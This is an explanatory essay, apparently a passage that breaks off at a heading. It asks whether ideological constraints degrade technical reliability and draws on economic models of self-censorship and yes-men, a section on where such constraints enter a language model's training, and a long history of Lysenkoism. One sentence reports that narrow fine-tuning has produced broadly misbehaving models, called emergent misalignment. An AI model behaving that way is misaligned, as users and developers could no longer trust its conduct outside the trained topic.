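# Does imposing ideological constraints on a reasoning system degrade its technical reliability?

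## The question, the proposed mechanisms and what would count as evidence

Governments, churches, universities and companies often set rules about what their members may say on political or moral topics. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do something similar when they train a model to refuse some questions or answer others in an approved way. Here, an ideological constraint means a rule, penalty or training signal that fixes what people may say or models may output on some topics for political or moral reasons, regardless of the evidence. The topics it covers are called contested topics.

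An ideological constraint affects what people say on contested topics, since that is its purpose. The harder question is whether it also reduces reliability on distant tasks, meaning technical work whose content is unrelated to those topics. For example, does a physicist who has to profess a false theory of history become worse at physics, or does a chatbot that has to give the official account of a massacre write worse software? Spillover is a loss of reliability on distant tasks that the constraint itself causes. Scholars disagree about how much of it occurred even under dictatorships.

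Technical reliability consists of capability, which is being able to do a task, and dependability, which is doing it correctly and reporting honestly in every context. An engineer who knows how to calculate the load on a bridge may still sign a false inspection report because the minister has already announced the opening date. He is capable but not dependable. If his old college stops teaching structural mechanics, its next graduates will not be able to calculate the load even if they want to. The engineer would pass an exam that these graduates would fail, so a finding about capability does not show whether a system is dependable.

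### Does one protected falsehood spread?

The argument that spillover is hard to avoid began as a reply to practical advice from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. His essay *The Kolmogorov option* holds up the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov as an example for scholars who live under an orthodoxy they cannot defeat. Kolmogorov, one of the founders of modern probability theory, kept silent in public about Stalin's purges, set up schools for gifted children and quietly protected Jewish researchers. Aaronson advises such scholars to build up honest work in areas that the authorities do not understand or care about, "like pure math, or butterfly taxonomy, or irregular verbs", and wait for the ideology to weaken. This advice assumes that a constraint stays roughly where the authorities put it. Aaronson also records, however, that in 1936 Kolmogorov joined other mathematicians in testifying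 against his former mentor, by many accounts because the police were blackmailing him.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, doubted that the shelter would last and explained why with a thought experiment in *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). In it, every government on earth decrees that lightning comes after thunder. Nothing practical depends on the claim, and even meteorologists hardly care. To explain away what people see, officials add that moisture in a storm slows light down.

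Facts are connected, so the doctrine causes trouble almost at once. Someone works out how much rain can slow light and gets a figure far too small. Someone else notices that old books all give the "wrong" order. The officials cannot admit that the doctrine is a pretence, because it would then stop working, so honest inquirers take it for a sincere mistake and write in to correct it. Alexander's real-life example is Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician in his twenties who saw that one of his results on optimization had implications for planned economies. He wrote to Stalin's government to explain that it was running the economy badly, and historians are puzzled that he survived.

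The most curious people are the most likely to make this mistake. A school that trains its students to question everything will produce more people who contradict the official doctrine on lightning than a school that drills them in approved answers, so the authorities close the first school, dismiss its teachers and promote the teachers from the second. Careerists willing to swear on camera that sound travels faster than light become department chairs. After a generation of this, students have worse teachers in every subject, including those unrelated to weather.

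The parable combines two routes by which damage could spread. The logical route affects only calculations that use the false fact, and a person designing a bridge never needs to know whether thunder precedes lightning. The route through people can reach any field, because it removes inquisitive minds wherever they work. Slate Star Codex's case for distant damage therefore rests mostly on a claim about character, that nobody can have "a mind that questions the stars but never thinks to question the Bible". Alexander offers no measurements to support it. In the first comment, a reader called hnau objected that the example is untypical, since anyone can see that the lightning doctrine is false and the society that enforces it gains nothing from it, whereas neither is true of Stalinism or medieval theology. The objection has some force, because fewer people will get into trouble over a doctrine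 that they cannot refute by simple observation, and an authority with a real interest in its doctrine may take more care over whom it punishes. Alexander does not oppose Kolmogorov's course either, though he calls it a band-aid and wants experienced scholars to add a "whisper network" that warns the young which subjects to avoid. To the extent that such networks work, the curious survive and spillover shrinks.

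Historians who have studied actual regimes report something less uniform. Gordin, Grunden and colleagues (2003), in *"Ideologically Correct" Science*, compared revolutionary France, the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, wartime Japan, the United States in the McCarthy years and Mao's China. In each, they looked for attempts by the state, or factions within it, to make science useful and also ideologically acceptable in its content and institutions. They guided the comparison with an ideal pattern in which the regime purges unacceptable scientists, recruits acceptable ones, trains a new generation and finally obtains the approved science. No regime came close to carrying out the whole programme systematically.

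Gordin and colleagues' verdict of "fleeting and superficial" applies to France alone. The Jacobins closed the Academy of Sciences in 1793, mainly out of resentment of royal privilege. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier was guillotined for his part in collecting taxes for the crown, but most of his colleagues went to work for the Revolution on gunpowder, military engineering and the metric system. Elsewhere the effects were deeper but often limited. By their account, the damage to Soviet biology under Lysenko, the most notorious case, did not spread to other sciences. Occasionally the doctrine did no harm. In 1964 Mao told a group of philosophers that matter is infinitely divisible, and the following year physicists in Beijing began to build a theory in which particles such as protons consist of smaller "stratons". The theory was essentially compatible with the quark model that physicists now accept.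 Gordin and colleagues attribute this mostly to "protective coloration", meaning that the physicists presented ordinary physics in ideologically approved terms.

They still write that ideology "always had a significant effect", whether or not anyone intended it, and they describe serious damage to scientific education in Germany and China. They argue that the damage was limited because regimes at war, or preparing for it, usually wanted weapons more than ideological purity. The authorities in Alexander's parable, by contrast, have no use for a physicist and lose nothing by destroying one. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether an authority needs technical results badly enough to spare the people who can produce them, and whether it can identify those people. Timing also matters, because harm done through teaching takes a generation to appear, and a count of discoveries in a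 regime's first ten years would miss it.

### Silence and flattery

Self-censorship means withholding or altering what one believes to avoid a penalty. In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), the economist Glenn Loury explained how it can take hold without an official censor, among people who broadly agree. Listeners cannot observe a speaker's values, so they ask what type of person would say such a thing. Loury assumes that the members most faithful to a community's values are generally also those who most want to remain in good standing, and that the community habitually shuns people who offend against its values. Someone who speaks offensively anyway is therefore probably less faithful than the average member, so listeners have sound statistical grounds for suspicion. Loyal members foresee this suspicion and keep quiet, which leaves the disloyal as the main speakers and makes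 the suspicion more accurate.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 90% of members are loyal and every member has a 20% chance of voicing a certain doubt. A listener who hears the doubt learns nothing about the speaker's loyalty, because the probability that a doubter is disloyal is 10%, the same as for any member. Now suppose shunning becomes a habit, and loyal members voice the doubt only 2% of the time, while disloyal members, who have less to lose, still voice it 20% of the time. The probability that a doubter is disloyal rises to 53%, even though no one's opinions have changed.

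On its own, this mechanism keeps the damage close to the contested topic, because members generally know which phrases are dangerous. Loury does give an example of the damage spreading. In the 1980s, American students pressed their universities to sell shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Even proposing to study the effects of sanctions was politically risky, because the most visible party warning that they would hurt black South Africans was the apartheid government, and so an economic question became a test of character. That question is still much more closely related to the moral issue than a distant task would be.

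Timur Kuran, also an economist, supplies a mechanism. His 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* defines preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification*). People who hide a preference often have to hide the knowledge behind it too. An official who privately thinks that a prestigious canal is a mistake cannot easily publish the soil survey that convinced him. The resulting gap in the data can mislead people with no stake in the dispute, such as a builder who looks for the survey years later and finds nothing.

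Distorted feedback is a different failure, in which reports or rewards reflect what superiors want to hear instead of what happened. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the standard model, shows that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm pays them on the supervisor's subjective judgement. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model in plain words in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. A boss wants to know some quantity X, such as the best value of a design parameter. An employee can work to obtain an estimate S, which becomes more accurate the harder he works. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own, B. If nobody will ever learn the true X, she can reward good work only by comparing S with B and paying more when they are close. But the employee can also earn that reward by finding out B, so he puts effort into studying the boss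 instead of the problem, and his report repeats her own opinion back to her.

This flattery can arise in an ordinary firm, without any ideology. An ideological constraint could make it worse by announcing B in advance and making it dangerous to measure X. The result depends on nobody learning X. A bridge collapse reveals X to everyone, and a failed software test reveals it within seconds, so the model predicts flattery where results are slow or hard to check and much less of it where they are quick and public. One of Hanson's readers remarked that it was more fashionable to disagree with management in the places they had worked, and guessed that this was more common in engineering. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the model's prediction.

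Flattery can be avoided even when X stays hidden. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) responded to Prendergast by proving that an optimally designed contract can induce the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. In practice, the people who would have to offer such a contract may be the obstacle. Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias that a boss in Prendergast's model should conceal her opinion until the last moment, whereas real bosses of yes-men usually broadcast theirs. He explains that these bosses have bosses too, who will think poorly of a manager whose subordinates disagree with her. In a tall hierarchy, each level then has reason to coach the level below on what to report, and the figure that reaches the top may depend little on what anyone measured.

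### Certificates and loyal appointments

Outsiders seldom check technical work themselves. They judge competence or honesty by trust signals, such as a degree, a job title or a benchmark score. An ideological constraint can make such a signal unreliable even if it doesn't change anyone's abilities.

If 1,000 candidates apply for an engineering certificate and half are competent, an honest exam that passes 90% of the competent and 10% of the rest would certify 450 competent candidates and 50 incompetent ones, so 90% of certificate holders would be competent. Suppose the authorities instead decide 40% of cases by a political loyalty test that passes half the candidates regardless of competence. The pass rate would fall to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% for competent candidates and rise to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26% for the others. There would then be 370 competent holders and 130 incompetent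 ones, so 74% of holders would be competent.

The number of graduates is still 500, so a ministry that only counts them would not notice the change. With these pass rates, if loyalty decides a share *q* of the cases, the chance that a certificate holder is competent falls linearly, as 0.9 − 0.4*q*. When *q* reaches 1, the chance is one half, the same as for a candidate picked at random. The example also assumes that loyalty and competence are unrelated, which favours the authorities. If Alexander is right that able people conform less readily, the loyalty test might pass 40% of the competent candidates and 60% of the rest, and 70% of certificate holders in the example would then be competent.

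An employer can repair much of the harm by testing the holders again. A new honest examination with the same pass rates, and with errors unrelated to those of the old one, would pass 333 of the 370 competent holders and 13 of the 130 incompetent ones, so 96% of those who passed would be competent. The immediate loss is therefore that employers must check competence they could previously take on trust. This grows into a loss of capability if the 130 incompetent holders become teachers and examiners.

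Something similar happened in China, where most universities shut in 1966. When they reopened in 1971, Gordin and colleagues relate, they admitted peasants, workers and soldiers on political criteria instead of school leavers who had passed a national examination. Many of the new students had no more than a junior high school preparation. These graduates later needed retraining to reach university level, and the older scientists who returned to authority after Mao's death often bypassed them in favour of a new generation. People behave this way when a degree is no longer a reliable sign of ability, but these graduates had also learned less, so the case combines a weaker signal with weaker training.

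Loyalty selection means choosing, promoting or dismissing people for political reliability or origin instead of competence. Political economists have mostly studied it at the top of the state. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's "Dictators and Their Viziers" with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In their model, a vizier, or chief adviser, who is good at judging situations is also good at judging which plot against the ruler will succeed, so a weak ruler may be safer with a less competent one. Zakharov (2016) reaches a similar result in "The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates". A subordinate's loyalty affects the dictator's chance of survival, and a capable subordinate has less reason to fight for the dictator because he could do well under the next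 ruler.

These models explain the choice of a security chief much better than the choice of a laboratory director, who cannot stage a coup. They apply to technical work mainly indirectly, when a minister whom the ruler picked for his mediocrity makes his own appointments.

Even where loyalty governs scientific appointments, the loss of ability depends on how many qualified people are willing to conform. Suppose ability runs evenly from 0 to 100 and conformity is unrelated to it. The best of ten candidates will score about 91 on average. If only five of the ten pass the political test, the best of those will average about 83, and if only one passes, the average drops to 50. Gordin and colleagues found that both Nazi Germany and Eisenhower's America had enough competent and politically acceptable scientists to fill the vacancies. They also found that the early Soviet government limited its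 losses by seeking politically reliable people for the universities, where they would teach the young, and putting ability first in the research institutes.

### Where a constraint can enter a language model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. A developer can introduce a constraint at this stage by leaving out documents on a contested topic or adding many copies of an approved account to the training data.

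The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Some of those examples may show a refusal, or an answer in an official framing. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, human raters or an automatic grader score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The constraint can enter through these scores, known as the reward, when graders mark down answers that the developer or the state disapproves of.

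The remaining two entry points come after training. The chatbot's operator can add standing instructions, which the user usually never sees, to the start of every conversation. An external filter, which is a separate program, can block a question before it reaches the model or delete an answer before it reaches the user.

Where a constraint is applied gives some idea of how far its effects could spread. A model uses the same weights for every task, so training it to avoid one subject might also make its arithmetic worse. Researchers have seen narrow fine-tuning produce broadly bad behaviour, which they call emergent misalignment. A filter does not change the weights, so it cannot make the model worse at algebra, although it may well block a harmless algebra problem that contains a forbidden name. Standing instructions do not change the weights either, but the model processes them with each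 request, so they can affect answers on any subject until somebody removes them. When a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can run the model without its usual instructions and filter, and see how much of the constraint remains.

### Three tests for any case

Much of what people offer as evidence of spillover comes from tasks too close to the contested topic. If a plant breeder has to reject genetics and then breeds poor wheat, the damage is within that topic. It may be disastrous, but everyone would predict it, and it leaves open whether the same country's metallurgists did worse. The first test is therefore whether the damaged task was distant from the contested topic. Distance is a matter of degree, as Loury's sanctions example shows, and it helps to ask whether anyone doing the task would ever have had to state, use or contradict the protected claim.

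The next test is whether the evidence includes a comparison without the constraint. Such comparisons can be much cleaner in AI experiments than in history. A researcher can measure a model before and after the ideological training or, better, train a second copy on the same amount of politically neutral material, because almost any further training can weaken some skills. Historians can compare different sciences under the same government, the same science in two countries, or one institution before and after a decree, but other things also differ in each case.

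The evidence must also separate the effects of the constraint from those of other causes, such as dismissals, war or poverty. Gordin and colleagues call individual cases of ideological interference "overdetermined", because explanations other than ideology exist both for the attacks and for the success of those who resisted them. Perhaps 15% of Germany's scientists lost their posts on racial and political grounds in the first year of Nazi rule, in a purge of the whole civil service that had little to do with anyone's theories. The war then killed a great many students. Either could explain a decline in German research after 1933, even if professing a doctrine made no scientist reason worse. Dismissals count as part of the constraint when people lose their posts for failing to say the approved thing. Dismissals for ancestry are also loyalty selection, but just as many people would have lost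 their posts this way if the regime had held no opinions about science.

Studies of AI face a similar difficulty. If a Chinese model writes worse code than an American one, the cause may be less computing power or poorer training data rather than state content rules.

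## Soviet biology under Lysenko

The Soviet suppression of genetics is among the most closely studied cases of a government settling a scientific question by decree. The question was how heredity works. Geneticists hold that living things inherit traits through discrete units called genes, and that a plant's genes do not change to suit its surroundings. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, denied that genes exist and taught that breeders could "retrain" a plant's heredity by changing its growing conditions. The Communist Party enforced his view from August 1948.

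### From a seed treatment to a national programme

Lysenko began with an idea that had some merit. Winter wheat needs a spell of cold before it will flower, so farmers sow it in autumn, and a hard winter can kill it. At a research station in Azerbaijan in the late 1920s, Lysenko worked on chilling the seed and sowing it in spring, a treatment called vernalization. Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go* quotes an early visitor who found him "fearless and undoubtedly talented" but also uneducated and extremely egotistical.

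*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) points out that American, Russian and German researchers had already studied the effect without finding that it raised yields. The effect was still useful in the laboratory. *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017) relates that Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant scientist, praised Lysenko's work at an international congress in 1932. Vavilov hoped to cross varieties from different parts of the world by controlling when they flowered.

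Soviet farming was meanwhile in crisis because Stalin's government had begun forcing peasants into collective farms. Officials wanted quick remedies. In November 1929, four plant specialists wrote in an agricultural newspaper that vernalization was promising but needed comprehensive testing before wide use. The government ordered farms to use it in 1931 anyway. By 1935, according to Borinskaya and colleagues, it had proved too laborious to be practical and sometimes harmful, because treated seed germinated less well. Yet the area sown with vernalized crops kept growing, from 2.1 million hectares in 1935 to 14 million in 1940, about 13% of the country's cultivated land, according to *Revelations in science* in the popular magazine Huxley.

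Lysenko kept official favour by promising more than his rivals. Geneticists said they could produce a new crop variety in four or five years, but he offered one in two or three, and soon reported successes that Borinskaya and colleagues call imaginary. When his methods failed, he blamed enemies, which appealed to Stalin, who was already looking for enemies everywhere. *A Brief History of Soviet Biology Under Lysenkoism* (2025) concludes from contradictions in Lysenko's articles that he was deceiving people and did not believe in his research.

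This is distorted feedback, though Prendergast's model of yes-men would suggest little of it in farming, because everyone can see the harvest. But a single harvest does not show what a seed treatment did, since weather, soil and sowing date also affect it. Isolating the treatment's effect requires sowing comparable fields with and without it, then calculating how much of the difference could be due to chance. Lysenko rejected the statistics needed for that calculation, so the true value of his methods stayed hidden from officials who might have wanted to know it.

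A dispute about peas illustrates the genetics Lysenko rejected. Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, had found that when a hybrid pea plant fertilizes itself, about three quarters of its offspring show the dominant form of a trait, such as yellow seeds instead of green. In 1939 N. I. Ermolaeva repeated some of Mendel's experiments and claimed the ratio was false, because many of her plant families departed from it.

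Small families are bound to depart from the 3:1 ratio by chance. If the true proportion is 3/4, the observed proportion in a family of *n* seeds has a standard deviation of √(3/(16*n*)), which is 12.5 percentage points for a family of 12. About 32% of families should fall more than one standard deviation from 3/4. Aaronson holds up Kolmogorov as a model of prudent silence, but in 1940 Kolmogorov published a reanalysis of Ermolaeva's figures. He found that 33% of families were more than one standard deviation away in one experiment and 31% in the other, and he called her data "a new brilliant confirmation of Mendel's laws".

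Stark and Seneta reworked Kolmogorov's analysis in *A.N. Kolmogorov's defence of Mendelism* (2011) and found that he had used a test meant for continuous quantities on counts of seeds, and had included families too small for his approximation. After they removed the small families, the data still agreed with Mendel, though less impressively than Kolmogorov had claimed. Lysenko and Ernst Kolman, a party philosopher who acted as the mathematical expert on Lysenko's side, published replies in 1940. Neither raised these objections, and Stark and Seneta think this was because the statistics were well beyond them.

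Kolman's reply appeared in the proceedings of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, where only the academy's members could publish or submit papers. Lysenko, who had become a member the year before, submitted it for him. A member's submission was supposed to guarantee that someone competent had vouched for the paper, and foreign readers could not easily tell that no one competent had vouched for Kolman's.

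### The purge and the session of August 1948

Lysenko gained most of his power through the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences, which the government set up in 1929 with Vavilov as president. Vavilov lost the presidency in 1935. In April 1937, during Stalin's Great Purge, Lysenko complained to the academy's governing body that its leaders were not supporting his work enough. The state executed the academy's president, A. I. Muralov, and his two deputies soon afterwards. In all, the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 academicians on false charges between 1936 and 1938. Lysenko became president in 1938.

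The following year Lysenko and Isaak Prezent, a philosopher who had helped him present his ideas as Marxist, wrote to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accusing Vavilov of anti-Soviet statements. Borinskaya and colleagues hold that this letter prompted Vavilov's arrest in 1940. Vavilov died of starvation in prison in 1943. Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics and remained its director until 1965 (Müller 2017, *A liszenkóizmus utolsó évei*).

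Lysenko's victory was not assured for years. After a public debate in 1936, the agricultural academy increased its funding for genetics. In October 1939, 53 scientists debated genetics for a week at a conference in Moscow, and the journal *Science and Society* printed three of the speeches in English as *Genetics in the Soviet Union* (1940). The party philosophers who presided rebuked Lysenko for using his administrative powers against opponents, but they accepted his charge that genetics had no practical use. After the war, geneticists campaigned against him with the help of British and American colleagues, and the Academy of Sciences elected the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin a member over Lysenko's objections.

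The Cold War then made the geneticists' foreign friends a liability, and the government needed someone to blame for another famine. Stalin had given Lysenko 200 grams of branching wheat seed, and Lysenko made a new promise, to harvest 15,000 kilograms per hectare from it. Ordinary Soviet wheat yielded 700 to 800. Earlier attempts to grow branching wheat on farms had failed, and Borinskaya and colleagues write that Lysenko knew this.

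About 700 people attended the agricultural academy's session, which opened in Moscow on July 31, 1948. Stalin had personally edited Lysenko's main speech and, as Gordin and colleagues note, toned it down. According to *Stalin och Lysenko*, a Swedish-language account, he also instructed Lysenko to say that the party's Central Committee had read and approved the speech, which was untrue. Until August 4, when the party newspaper *Pravda* printed the speech, some participants believed that the party would leave scientific questions to scientists. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Lysenko announced the Central Committee's approval only in his closing statement.

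Three of the eight recanted at once, and four more did so later. Only the geneticist Joseph Rapoport refused. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for ten years. Recantations made under such pressure did not show what anyone believed. The physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother and president of the Academy of Sciences, publicly endorsed Lysenko's ideas that month and wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful".

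Because he submitted, the government let him deal with Lysenko's opponents inside the academy himself, and the academy lost fewer staff than the universities did. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a wheat breeder who had studied under Nikolai Vavilov, also preserved his ability to work by giving a false public account of his methods. He had used genetic methods to develop a high-yielding wheat resistant to rust, a fungal disease, but told the session that he had followed Lysenko's school. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov treat his success as evidence that the campaign against genetics was less comprehensive than people had assumed.

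Far more people lost their positions. On August 23 the minister of higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's doctrine. Borinskaya and colleagues quote a later Soviet inquiry's figure of 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, dismissed that autumn alone, and several thousand people dismissed, demoted or removed from leading posts overall. Officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. Prezent, the philosopher, became head of the biology faculty at Moscow State University and of the department of Darwinism in Leningrad. Students, farm managers and ministries would normally take such posts as proof of scientific standing, but Prezent's showed only that the party trusted him. Scientists who knew the field were harder to mislead. In 1945, for example, the leaders of the Academy of Sciences had protested against Lysenko's election to its governing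 council, citing his poor scientific reputation.

### Lysenko's institutions after his fall

News of Lysenko's failures eventually reached the Soviet leadership. In 1951 Prezent lost his posts and his party membership, and in 1952 a botanical journal published criticism of Lysenko with Stalin's permission. *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (Pollock, 2009) describes harsh criticism of him in the Central Committee during Stalin's last years. But Stalin died in March 1953, and Lysenko won over Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, with new promises of higher yields. Lysenko gave up the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1956 but remained Khrushchev's personal adviser on agriculture.

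Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and genetics returned to Soviet teaching the next year. Gordin (2018), in *Lysenko unemployed*, argues against the "rise and fall" narrative of the many accounts that end there, and stresses that discarded scientific institutions have to be disestablished along with discarded theories. The agricultural academy is an example of what can happen otherwise. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August 1948 session, was its president from 1965 to 1978. Borinskaya and colleagues add that Lysenko's followers still ran departments at agricultural colleges, and even several universities, where they trained new supporters.

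A biology degree from one of those departments looked much the same on paper as one from Leningrad, but the content could be very different. In Leningrad, the geneticist Mikhail Lobashev had published a genetics textbook in 1963, the first since the session. Saito and Semenov, in *How was biology education reformed in Russia after the Lysenko period?*, found that genetics was almost unknown at provincial universities when the reform began, and that thousands of biology teachers had to take part, some unwillingly. Nor could employers easily learn from published accounts what had gone wrong. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* reports that the authorities confined Zhores Medvedev, a biologist who had written a history of the affair, in a psychiatric hospital and later expelled him while he was visiting London. Criticism of this past remained forbidden until about 1990.

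### How far the damage travelled

Most of the documented harm lies within the contested topic, which includes plant breeding and evolutionary biology. Lysenko denied that members of a species compete with one another and replaced natural selection with direct adaptation to the environment. Medical genetics, which traces diseases through genes, could hardly continue without contradicting him. Some applications that seem remote from the topic also depended on genetics. *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly* describes a proposal by the Soviet geneticist Alexander Serebrovsky to control insect pests by releasing insects with rearranged chromosomes, a method that works only if chromosomes behave as geneticists say they do. He proposed it decades before others adopted the principle of using a pest's own reproduction to control it, but the proposal made no progress in the political turmoil of the 1930s.

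Cytology, the study of cells, is a less clear case. Chromosomes are parts of cells, so the ban would have affected cytologists who studied them, but it might not have affected those who studied cell membranes. In 1950, however, official meetings celebrated Olga Lepeshinskaia, who added a falsehood on a different subject by claiming to have seen cells form out of unstructured living substance. Microbiologists had to contend with Gevork Bosh'ian's claim that viruses turn into bacteria and back.

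Ideological enforcement also reached physiology, which was further from Lysenko's own field. From June 28 to July 4, 1950, two Soviet academies held a joint session to enforce the teachings of Ivan Pavlov, the physiologist famous for his experiments on reflexes in dogs. *The Pavlovian interpretation of speech and aphasia* reports that speakers accused Alexander Luria of having departed from Pavlov's principles. Luria was rehabilitating patients with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. At a similar session the next year, critics attacked psychiatrists, including Grunya Sukhareva, a pioneer in the study of autism. *Pioneering, prodigious and perspicacious* reports that they labelled her work "anti-Pavlovian" and "reactionary".

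Treating aphasia doesn't require a position on whether genes exist, so Luria's work was distant from Lysenko's doctrine. But the accusation against him concerned Pavlov, whose theory of reflexes does bear on how the brain produces speech. The party had in effect created another contested topic, and Luria worked on it. Lepeshinskaia's claims about cells were another such topic. Borinskaya and colleagues write that party ideologists selected a "Lysenko" for each discipline as its sole authority. Harm to a physiologist from a rule about physiology is not spillover from a rule about heredity, even when the same officials imposed both rules.

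This distinction partly resolves a disagreement among historians. Gordin and colleagues argue that Lysenko and his followers failed to extend their influence to other sciences, whereas Borinskaya and colleagues see a "ripple effect" that touched the whole scientific community. Both descriptions can be largely right if a single campaign by Stalin against Western influence targeted biology in 1948 and physiology and linguistics in 1950. The events in biology and physiology were also connected through people such as Leon Orbeli, a physiologist who headed the biological division of the Academy of Sciences in August 1948 and lost that position when he refused to repent. In 1950 he was one of the main people accused at the Pavlov session. His earlier refusal may have made him a target, though the later charges were about physiology.

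The treatment of statisticians is harder to reconcile with Gordin and colleagues' claim. Vasily Nemchinov, a statistician who directed Moscow's leading agricultural college, told the August session that he could verify the chromosome theory statistically. A national conference of statisticians in Tashkent censured him later that year, partly for giving statistics "the role of arbiter over other sciences". He lost his directorship and his chair. At the same conference Vsevolod Romanovsky, a leading mathematical statistician, had to confess to ideological errors. Around 1949 the eminent mathematician Sergei Bernstein was about to publish the fifth edition of his probability textbook. He refused to cut a few pages on Mendel, and the publisher stopped the book in page proofs. Stark and Seneta take these episodes from the historian O. B. Sheynin. They add that by 1950 Boris Gnedenko, a close associate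 of Kolmogorov, saw probability theory itself coming under attack and regretted that leading mathematicians had defended Mendel.

The loss of Bernstein's book harmed people whose work was far from genetics, such as engineers who used it to learn probability. The harm was limited, since the fourth edition had come out only in 1946 and the dispute was about a few pages. The complaint against Nemchinov was potentially much more serious. People use statistics to compare drugs or alloys, and a government that consistently refused to let them settle questions this way would have made all such comparisons less reliable. None of these episodes shows that happening. They show statisticians getting into trouble where their subject overlapped with heredity, which is roughly the logical route in Alexander's lightning parable.

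The evidence on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, is thinner. Borinskaya and colleagues list it among the fields that the aftermath of August 1948 "jeopardized", together with mathematical logic and certain areas of physics and chemistry. Proof of damage here would be important because designing an automatic control system has nothing to do with wheat, but they mention cybernetics only in passing and describe no project that suffered. A threat to a field is weak evidence that its work got worse. In physics, for example, the authorities dropped a session planned to condemn quantum theory and relativity because the nuclear programme was militarily important.

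Pollock's account gives a reason to doubt that biology did lasting damage to other fields. He finds that in the later 1950s, scientific truthfulness became more important relative to loyalty to the party line in nearly every other field of Soviet science, even as Khrushchev kept Lysenko in power in agriculture. If protecting a false theory in one field steadily damaged the others, we would not expect them to improve while that protection continued. However, Pollock is describing party ideology, not the quality of research.

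The behaviour of scientists in distant fields is also evidence against Alexander's claim that such a regime weeds out inquisitive minds everywhere. In 1955 three biologists drafted a letter to the party leadership demanding an end to Lysenko's domination, and more than 300 scientists signed it. They included the physicists Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg, all future Nobel laureates, and heads of the nuclear and space programmes. Over the next two years several of the academy's physics institutes set up genetics laboratories. Physicists had more protection than most people, so their independence is weak evidence about what happened in, say, chemical engineering, but it does show that some fields kept the ability and willingness to contradict an official falsehood.

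### Separating the doctrine from the terror

Arrests and executions would have damaged Soviet biology even if the party had held no view on heredity. Eliava, a bacteriologist in Georgia, worked on bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. The police arrested him in January 1937, accused him of spying for France and executed him that July. *An Alternative Cure* mentions speculation that he had quarrelled with Lavrentiy Beria, then a powerful party official. There was no campaign against his science, and the state went on building the institute planned for his research, whose staff moved in two years later.

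At Vavilov's Institute of Plant Industry, the two causes are much harder to separate. Borinskaya and colleagues count at least 10 leading researchers who were shot or died in prison, 12 more who spent many years in prison or exile, and over 26 whom the new director dismissed after Vavilov's arrest. The institute lost more people than they count among all the biologists of Nazi Germany, where two were murdered and 39 lost their posts for political or racial reasons. The new director was a former student of Vavilov who had sided with Lysenko, so the dismissals were loyalty selection in the strict sense. The executions, however, were part of a purge that was also killing people in every other profession.

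The order of events helps somewhat to separate the effects of the doctrine from those of the purge. Most of the killing took place before the war, but genetics stayed on the curriculum and biologists kept criticizing Lysenko until 1948. After the August session that year, the state relied mainly on dismissals, laboratory closures and a ban on teaching, although at least three scientists took their own lives. The gap in genetics education after 1948 is therefore mostly an effect of the doctrine. But the doctrine might not have silenced people so quickly without the memory of the purge. Yurii Polianskii, a biologist and war veteran whom Lysenko had attacked in his speech, recalled in 1987 that he and his colleagues had feared breaking under torture and incriminating their friends.

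Other communist countries offer a rough comparison, because Moscow pressed them to adopt the doctrine but they had not gone through the same purge. Nearly all made Lysenko's biology compulsory in teaching. In East Germany, however, almost the only researcher who tried to show that acquired traits can be inherited was Georg Schneider, who worked on axolotls. Hungarian biologists began to criticize the doctrine openly in 1953, over a decade before it lost official protection in the Soviet Union. The Chinese government imported some of Lysenko's planting methods, but their effects are hard to separate from those of a far larger agricultural disaster.

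The Soviet famines should also be considered separately from Lysenko's doctrine. About 6 million people died in 1932 and 1933, when vernalization had been in use for barely two years. Borinskaya and colleagues attribute the state of agriculture at that time to collectivization, grain seizures, drought and crop failures. The postwar famine, which killed around 2 million, came before the ban on genetics. Both famines helped Lysenko's career because they made the government more willing to believe his promises of more grain within two or three years.

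## Physics in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany

Soviet ideologues accused physicists, as well as geneticists, of contradicting Marxism. They objected to relativity (Albert Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity) and quantum mechanics (the theory of atoms and smaller particles). In Nazi Germany, a group of physicists attacked modern physics as Jewish. Physics still survived far better in both countries than genetics did in the Soviet Union.

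This comparison does not directly test spillover, because a physicist who uses relativity is working on the contested topic itself. It is puzzling that the doctrine did so little harm even there. Germany also offers evidence on work far from the contested topic. In 1933 and 1934, its universities lost more than 1,100 researchers because of their ancestry or politics, whatever they worked on, and an economist has since measured some of the effects.

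### The charge of "physical idealism"

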